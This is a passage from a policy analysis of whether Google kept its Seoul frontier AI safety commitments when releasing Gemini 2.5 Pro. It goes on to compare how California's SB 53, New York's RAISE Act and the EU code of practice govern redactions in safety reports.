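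The expanded card is substantive. The 9 May version defines each critical level and gives scores for most of Google's tests. On a new cybersecurity benchmark, the experimental model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google disclosed that this performance had passed the alert threshold and that, in response, it was testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. It also repeated some of the cybersecurity tests on an updated version of the model released that month, but relied on the experimental version's results for the other risks.

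The warning about cyberattacks shows why the delay mattered. Google published no framework results before 28 April, so people used the model for 34 days without knowing that it had come close enough to a critical level to trigger the company's response plan. Paragraph I leaves open whether Google knew this on 25 March.

The expanded card also leaves out findings from outside testers. Google wrote that both its own staff and outside testers evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that it would "report solely on internal evaluations", and gave no reason. Its staff did not ask experts to assess the model's open-ended answers on chemical risks, although they did so for the other three domains. The outside testers covered chemistry, but the card does not include their findings. On chemical weapons, readers therefore have only multiple-choice scores, which Google itself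 treats as evidence of knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient to cause harm.

The wording favours Google on timing, but even a lenient reader should find the card incomplete, because paragraph VII also covers the outside evaluations. Google fulfilled the duty late and only in part, unless the exception covers what it left out.

### Whether the exception could excuse the omissions

The exception cannot justify the delay. Disclosing that a model is below a critical level does not help an attacker and reveals little to a competitor. An unfinished report may be a good practical excuse for the delay, but it is not one of the two grounds in paragraph VII.

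Google has a better case for withholding the outside testers' findings on chemical and biological weapons. Under the test set out earlier, it could keep back the testers' prompts and methods, but it should still have published, in general terms, what they tested and what they found.

The commercial-sensitivity exception is hardest to justify for the testers' names. Google gave three of them to a magazine in August, apparently without fear of harm, and it is hard to see why they would have been more sensitive in April. Keeping AISI's role secret had little value either. Nolan and Kahn pointed out that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, and Google's G7 report mentions "a government body" that tested Gemini 1.5. AISI may have asked Google to keep quiet about the new model, which would explain Google's silence, but paragraph VII does not include an evaluator's preference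 among the reasons for withholding information.

Google did not invoke the exception in any of the statements that Fortune and TIME reported, or in either version of the card. It said that the release was experimental, that a report was on its way, and that it would publish a fuller one "once per model family". None of these reasons concerns danger or commercial harm. Google had a clear opportunity to invoke the exception, because Nolan and Kahn quoted it in their article while they were asking the company for answers. Google may have applied the exception to the outside results without saying so. It did not need the exception to justify the late report, because the commitments set no deadline.

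### Paragraph VIII: explaining the part outsiders played

On the strictest reading, paragraph VIII requires a company to explain, when it releases each model, which outsiders took part. Google failed that standard. The first card does not mention outside testing, and the second mentions testers without identifying them. PauseAI found neither testers' names nor any statement about governments in the technical reports Google published up to June.

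Under the most lenient reading, a company need only publish a general description of the process, and it may do so anywhere. Google can cite its G7 report of 22 April, where it explained that independent groups design their own evaluations of its frontier models, "where appropriate", and that the results go to the internal team and to governance groups. Some groups work full-time on a model and others give it one or two days a week. This is more informative than what many signatories have published.

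But a general account has to be accurate, as the discussion of paragraph VIII argued, and this one gave the wrong impression about the model then in public use. The only example in that passage is a government body testing Gemini 1.5, so a reader would reasonably have assumed that a government institute had also examined the more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. AISI had not done so, and Google left the assumption uncorrected for four months, although journalists had already asked it the question directly.

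Google therefore breached paragraph VIII, and this charge has the best support of the four. The breach is not quite as clear as PauseAI presents it, because paragraph VIII does not require companies to answer reporters and mentions governments only as an example of outsiders who might be involved. A company that had published a current and accurate description could have declined to comment without breaking the commitment.

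Google's statement to TIME partly remedied the problem by identifying testers and disclosing an unflattering fact about AISI, but it gave no dates for the firms' work and did not mention American testing. AISI's access also does not show that Google shared unpublished information with its own government in Washington. Fortune had asked about the American institute in April, but neither Google's reported replies nor the August statement answered the question.

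### The best-practice list

Among the items on the list, signatories affirmed that they would use external red-teaming and publicly report a model's capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use.

A strict reader would expect the public report on the day of release, since people need to know a product's limits when they start using it. That reader would also find that the first model card had too little detail. Google listed four suitable uses, such as advanced coding, but no unsuitable ones. Under limitations, it wrote that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models", such as hallucinations, which is also true of almost any competitor's model.

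A lenient reader would note that the item sets no deadline and that Google published benchmark scores, intended uses and limitations within 22 days. Google also has a general policy on prohibited uses of its AI products, which could supply the missing information on inappropriate use. External red-teaming took place, and the list does not require it before release.

The lenient reading is more convincing for this list, because it contains practices that companies agreed to implement rather than detailed duties. Google met both items, though it was slow and its account of limitations was close to boilerplate. The charge in press accounts of the letter that Google failed to "publicly report" its risk assessments goes beyond this item, which does not mention them. Risk assessments belong under paragraph VII.

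### Google's defence and its critics

In April, a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". In August, Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" during development. It said Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

That last claim is hard to reconcile with Google's admission that AISI received the model after release. It can be defended only if development continued after 25 March. In a sense it did, because Google updated the model in May and released a final version later. AISI's findings could have influenced those versions, but not the decision to release the March version to the public, which is what the critics were asking about.

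PauseAI argued that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I by publishing its first report late and leaving out external testing, and the letter of paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments were involved. The distinction between spirit and letter is useful, but the first complaint is misplaced. Paragraph I is about assessing risks, which a company can do thoroughly without publishing anything. Late publication falls under paragraph VII, and counts against Google under paragraph I only as a hint that the tests were unfinished.

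The parliamentarians overstated parts of their case. They wrote that only a minimal model card had appeared a month after release, and did not mention the much fuller version that Google had published four months before their letter. They also called Google one of the first companies to abandon the commitments, although several signatories had published no framework by then. These errors weaken the charge about public reporting, but the charge about outside testers is accurate.

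The letter ends by demanding that Google define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and identify the government agencies and other testers for each release, with the dates of their work. By making the first two demands, the signatories in effect admit that the Seoul text doesn't define deployment or set a deadline for the reports. Meeting the third would commit Google explicitly to the strict reading of paragraph VIII. The number of people who have signed the letter has since grown from 60 to 63.

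Google's supporters could object that other companies disclosed less. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card, and published none for GPT-4.1. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. TIME wrote on the day of the letter that xAI had yet to release a safety report on Grok 4, although xAI's model card is dated nine days earlier. By the end of August, Google had published far more about dangerous capabilities than a company that released no report.

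The comparison was less favourable to Google in March. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had released system cards where Google had not, and that Google's launch announcement did not mention safety once. In any case, the objection is about whether it is fair to single out Google. Broken promises by its competitors would not mean that Google had kept its own. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too, and had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London.

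### What the British government said

Members of parliament had raised the issue with the government before the letter appeared. On 24 June 2025 a member asked whether the technology secretary would discuss the Seoul commitments with Google. On 2 July the technology secretary was asked for his assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), from a website that republishes parliamentary records, shows that the minister Feryal Clark answered the first question on 2 July and the second on 7 July, in the same words.

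Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that AISI was in discussions with all major developers about their frameworks. She welcomed Google's recent framework for its attention to deception by AI models. She did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro or say whether Google had complied. Asked on the same day what the government was doing to make every signatory honour its promises, Clark again cited the government's expectation and AISI's discussions.

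The government was unusually well placed to answer because AISI belongs to Clark's department, which could have found out whether and when the institute had received the model. The public learned from a magazine, 53 days after her second answer, that AISI had got access only after release. The model was already on sale, and the department could have published the date AISI received it without judging whether Google had complied with a voluntary text. A minister may have reasons to avoid that judgment, especially when AISI depends on Google for access.

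### Gemini 3

Google handled its next major model differently. AISI had access to Gemini 3 before release, and the member who asked about other companies' models in January 2026 treated this as known. Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro also included findings by outside testers, which the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had omitted.

The improvement came after the letter, but the letter may not have caused it. Google may have already planned the change, or AISI may have asked for earlier access. Google also did not fully meet the parliamentarians' third demand. Its report gives no dates for the tests. An outsider can learn that AISI saw Gemini 3 in time, but not how long AISI had or whether Google changed anything as a result.

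## How later rules limit redaction

Under the Seoul commitments, a company can remove a passage from a model report without telling anyone. Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, have since set rules on what companies may remove. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

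The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, that the major developers already published safety frameworks but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework and, by the time they release each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

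In 2026, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and gave it almost the same redaction clause.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company gives in full to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and what it publishes in summary. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

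| | Seoul commitments | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for withholding | Increased risk; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity; public safety; US national security; compliance with federal or state law | The same as in California | Keeping safety and security measures effective; sensitive commercial information |
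| Must the company weigh secrecy against public benefit? | Yes for commercial information, arguably also for risk | No, but the redaction must be "necessary" | No, but the redaction must be "necessary" | No |
| Must it disclose that it redacted, and why? | No | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction permits | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction permits | No |
| Must it keep the full text? | No | Yes, for five years | Yes, for five years | Yes, records of tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market |
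| Who may see the full text? | Trusted actors, "as appropriate" | Nobody outside the company has an express right to it | Nobody outside the company has an express right to it | The AI Office |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers | None in the code; under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

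### What a marked redaction tells readers

A company that redacts a document under SB 53 must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. A note such as "one test score removed from the section on biological weapons, to protect public safety" would meet this requirement. The company may give less detail if the description would itself cause the harm the redaction is meant to prevent, for example by revealing a secret threat, but it may not omit the note merely to avoid awkward questions.

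Marking redactions also gives a company whose model did well a reason to publish its score, since many readers who see that a score is missing will suspect it was bad. The companies that still withhold their scores then look worse, so those with middling results have a reason to publish too. Silent omissions under the Seoul commitments don't create this pressure. The effect is weaker for hazardous material, since a company may have a sound reason to withhold even a reassuring result.

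SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead readers about whether they follow their frameworks. In the earlier example of a report with 20 results, the company withheld the three most hazardous and left readers to believe that its model had never reached an alert level. A large developer that did this in California would risk breaking the rules on both redactions and misleading statements. It could defend itself against the second charge by showing that its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

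### Who can check the redaction

A marked redaction shows readers that text is missing, but someone has to see that text to judge whether the company had to remove it. SB 53 requires companies to keep the text for five years but gives no agency an express right to inspect it. The Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to suspect a violation.

Employees could supply those grounds. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe it broke the law. Such an employee may have read the full report, and would then know if the company had labelled an embarrassing result a trade secret. New York offers less help because its final act contains no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law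 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have given officials much better access. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a duty to make the unredacted safety protocol available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Developers would also have had to pay for an independent audit every year and publish a redacted summary of it. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) adds that they would have had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. For a model used for three years, the total would have been eight years instead of the present five.

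The amendments did help readers of the published documents, however. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the earlier version let companies redact to protect employees' or customers' privacy and to keep "confidential information" from release. A company can make almost anything confidential by marking it so. The amended act drops privacy and confidentiality as grounds for redaction but keeps trade secrets, a narrower category. It also adds national security and the developer's cybersecurity as grounds. A company in New York will therefore need a better reason for a redaction than confidentiality alone, though officials will find it harder to check that reason.

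The state could restore some of the lost access without a new law. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, and that office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. The act does not specify whether the frameworks would be unredacted.

Officials have the best access under the European code. A company gives the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and its unredacted model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days for the report if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version, which must already contain its reasons for going ahead. The report must also include the safety margins, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which let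 officials form their own view of what a score means.

The duty to send an unredacted model report has one exception, for redactions that national security laws require. This could matter for American companies, because the US government now tests some models in classified settings. If American law prohibited a company from disclosing a classified finding about biological weapons, the code would not require the company to send that finding to the EU.

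### One redaction under four sets of rules

Suppose an American company's internal report on a new model includes a finding of this kind. An outside evaluator ran a trial in which novices used the model to plan how to produce a biological weapon, and they did well enough that the model exceeded the company's alert level. Before publishing the report, the company removes the result and the evaluator's name.

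Under the Seoul commitments, neither removal would pass the four-step test unless the evaluator faced a specific threat. But if the company removes both without saying so, outsiders won't even know that the trial took place. The company should still share the full finding with the US government or another trusted actor, but nobody can penalise it if it does not.

In California, the company would have to note that it had removed the result of a biological weapons test and explain why. Outsiders would learn that the test took place and that the company considers the result too dangerous to publish. If a journalist asked whether the model had reached its alert level, the company would find it hard to argue that answering yes or no endangers public safety. Redacting the outcome, as opposed to the method, may therefore not be "necessary", but only a court could settle that.

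SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a developer that writes that one outside organisation ran one trial has probably met that duty without naming the evaluator. It has no redaction to mark, because the published text never contained the name. If it instead publishes the internal report with the name blacked out, it has to justify the redaction. None of the permitted grounds fits well, since a testing firm's name is unlikely to be a trade secret.

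A company that removes passages from a full report has to mark each one, but it can leave out the same details without marking anything if it writes a short summary from the start. The law partly limits this freedom, because the summary has to cover the results and must not mislead. Leaving out the only test in which the model reached an alert level would probably break both rules. But a company could still leave out the effect size, the number of participants and the trial conditions without redacting anything.

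From January 2027, New York's rules would give an outsider the same information as California's. New York's act requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles risks, while California requires only a description of how it approaches them. New York's wording applies to the framework, not to the report on a model, so it would not reveal anything more about the trial.

Under the European code, the AI Office would receive the result, a description of the trial, samples from it, and the company's reasons for choosing this evaluator, which the company could hardly explain without naming the evaluator. An outsider would see a summary with a "high-level" account of the results. The company could remove the finding from that account if publishing it would weaken the company's safeguards, and would not have to mark the removal. The outsider might read only that the company had assessed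 biological risks and judged them acceptable.

A reader in California would therefore know that something had been redacted, but not whether any official had seen it. In Europe, an official would have the finding, but the public might not know it existed. A company that publishes one report worldwide would have to mark its redactions to comply with California's rule, so European readers could also see where text was removed, even though their own code does not require this.

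### Where the later rules are looser than Seoul

Neither California nor New York requires a company to weigh a trade secret against the public's interest in it. Suppose a company's case for releasing a model depends almost entirely on a new method of monitoring the model's behaviour, which no competitor has. Outsiders cannot judge the case without knowing roughly how the method works. Under paragraph VII of the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, the company would have to ask whether the commercial harm of disclosure was out of proportion to the benefit of letting outsiders judge. In either state, it could redact the description once it had established that the method was a trade secret and that redaction was necessary to protect it.

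The states' category is narrower than Seoul's, though. SB 53 does not define trade secrets, but American law generally limits the term to information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unfavourable comparison with a competitor's model would rarely qualify, although a company might try to call it "sensitive commercial information" under the Seoul text. The state laws therefore protect the public better when a result is embarrassing but harmless, while Seoul's wording is better when the secret is real and the public has a strong reason to know it.

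For the public, the European code combines the weaker parts of the Seoul and California approaches. It protects "sensitive commercial information", the same broad category as at Seoul, but contains neither Seoul's weighing of harm against benefit nor California's duty to mark what is missing. The introduction to the chapter says that the level of detail in reports should be proportionate to the risk, so a more dangerous model calls for a fuller report. It does not require a company to justify removing commercial information by comparing the harm with the benefit.

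The code also requires companies to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they need not publish one for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The Seoul commitments contain no such condition for frameworks. Under the code, a company that decides publication is unnecessary could give its whole framework to the AI Office and nothing to the public. This could be why Mistral signed the code but had published no framework by June 2026, though it may have had other reasons.

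The American laws protect some interests that the Seoul text does not mention. A company may redact to comply with any federal or state law, even if publication would be neither dangerous nor commercially harmful. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. If a testing agreement with the government prohibited a company from publishing the findings, the company might argue that it did not even have to tell the public that it had withheld them. NIST has not disclosed enough about the agreements with CAISI to make clear whether they contain such terms and would count as contracts under SB 53.

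California is also looser on risks from a company's own use of its models. Paragraph I of the Seoul text covers a model's whole life, so the promise of public transparency arguably extends to risks that arise before release. In California, large developers send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. A California legislative analysis shows that a late amendment removed these assessments from what developers must publish. Lawmakers were concerned that publishing the documents could threaten public safety, but they exempted the whole report rather than just its dangerous passages.

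In other respects the laws are much firmer than the Seoul commitments. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, excluding only access mainly for development or evaluation. If this definition had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could hardly have relied on the word "experimental", because it had opened the model to all its free users. If the model was large enough to be covered, Google would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments on the day of release.

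### What companies have published under the new rules

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. The plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system. Anthropic announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue as a voluntary policy alongside the framework. OpenAI's counterpart, the Frontier Governance Framework, dates from May 2026.

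The website TensorFeed described the result as a voluntary policy that a company can revise whenever it wants, alongside a compliance document that it "cannot quietly walk back". Under SB 53, a large developer can still weaken its framework, but not quietly, because it must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. The Seoul commitments also require public reasons for a change, but they set no deadline or penalty. If SB 53 had applied in 2025, xAI and Google would have had to explain the revisions that SaferAI found unexplained, assuming the companies used the revised documents to comply with the law.

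That assumption matters because a company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the compliance document. California can penalise a large developer that does not follow the framework it wrote under the act. If a promise appears only in a voluntary policy, the Attorney General would probably have to show that the company made a misleading statement about risk, which is harder to prove than a broken promise.

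The same division affects redactions. SB 53's marking rule applies to documents that a company publishes to comply with the act. Anthropic's promise to mark every redaction in its Risk Reports is part of its voluntary policy. If Anthropic publishes a Risk Report only under that policy, it could change the promise without breaking SB 53's marking rule. Readers have firmer protection when a system card contains the summaries that SB 53 requires.

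The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The timing suggests that legal deadlines prompted the companies to write more, though competitors and customers may also have influenced most of the five. The laws do little to fix the weaknesses. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and its use of third parties, but not to set a numerical threshold or undergo an audit.

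It is less clear how companies have marked redactions in these documents. Few marks would prove little, because a summary can leave out information without showing a gap. Readers can learn more by comparing a company's summaries over time. If a company published the number of participants in its biological trials for one model but not for the next, it may have decided to withhold the figure.

### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

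Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties in SB 53, and it is unclear whether California has challenged any company's redactions. Lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to the legislative analysis. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Under the AI Act, a European company with a turnover of €500 million could be fined €15 million, or 3%. The Californian penalty applies to each violation, but the act does not specify whether a report with ten unmarked redactions contains one violation or ten.

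A developer below the revenue threshold must follow the redaction rules in the documents it publishes, but the civil penalties in both states apply only to large developers.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as aligning the law more closely with California's. This helps companies, which can prepare one set of documents for both states, but New York gave up its stronger rules on audits and official access before anyone could find out how they worked.

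Federal law could displace both states' rules. Skadden noted that the White House issued an executive order aimed at curbing such state laws shortly before New York enacted its own. SB 53 ceases to apply only to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, and an executive order does not by itself repeal a state law. On 9 July 2026, the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) still described SB 53's duties as in effect.

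An act of Congress would be a more serious threat. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the government's goal of replacing the patchwork of state rules with a federal law. It finds that American and foreign rules already converge on four measures, including publishing a company's safety framework, "often in redacted form". Congress could adopt that measure without the duty to mark and justify redactions. Companies would then be legally required to publish their frameworks, but they could again remove passages without telling readers, as they can under the Seoul commitments.
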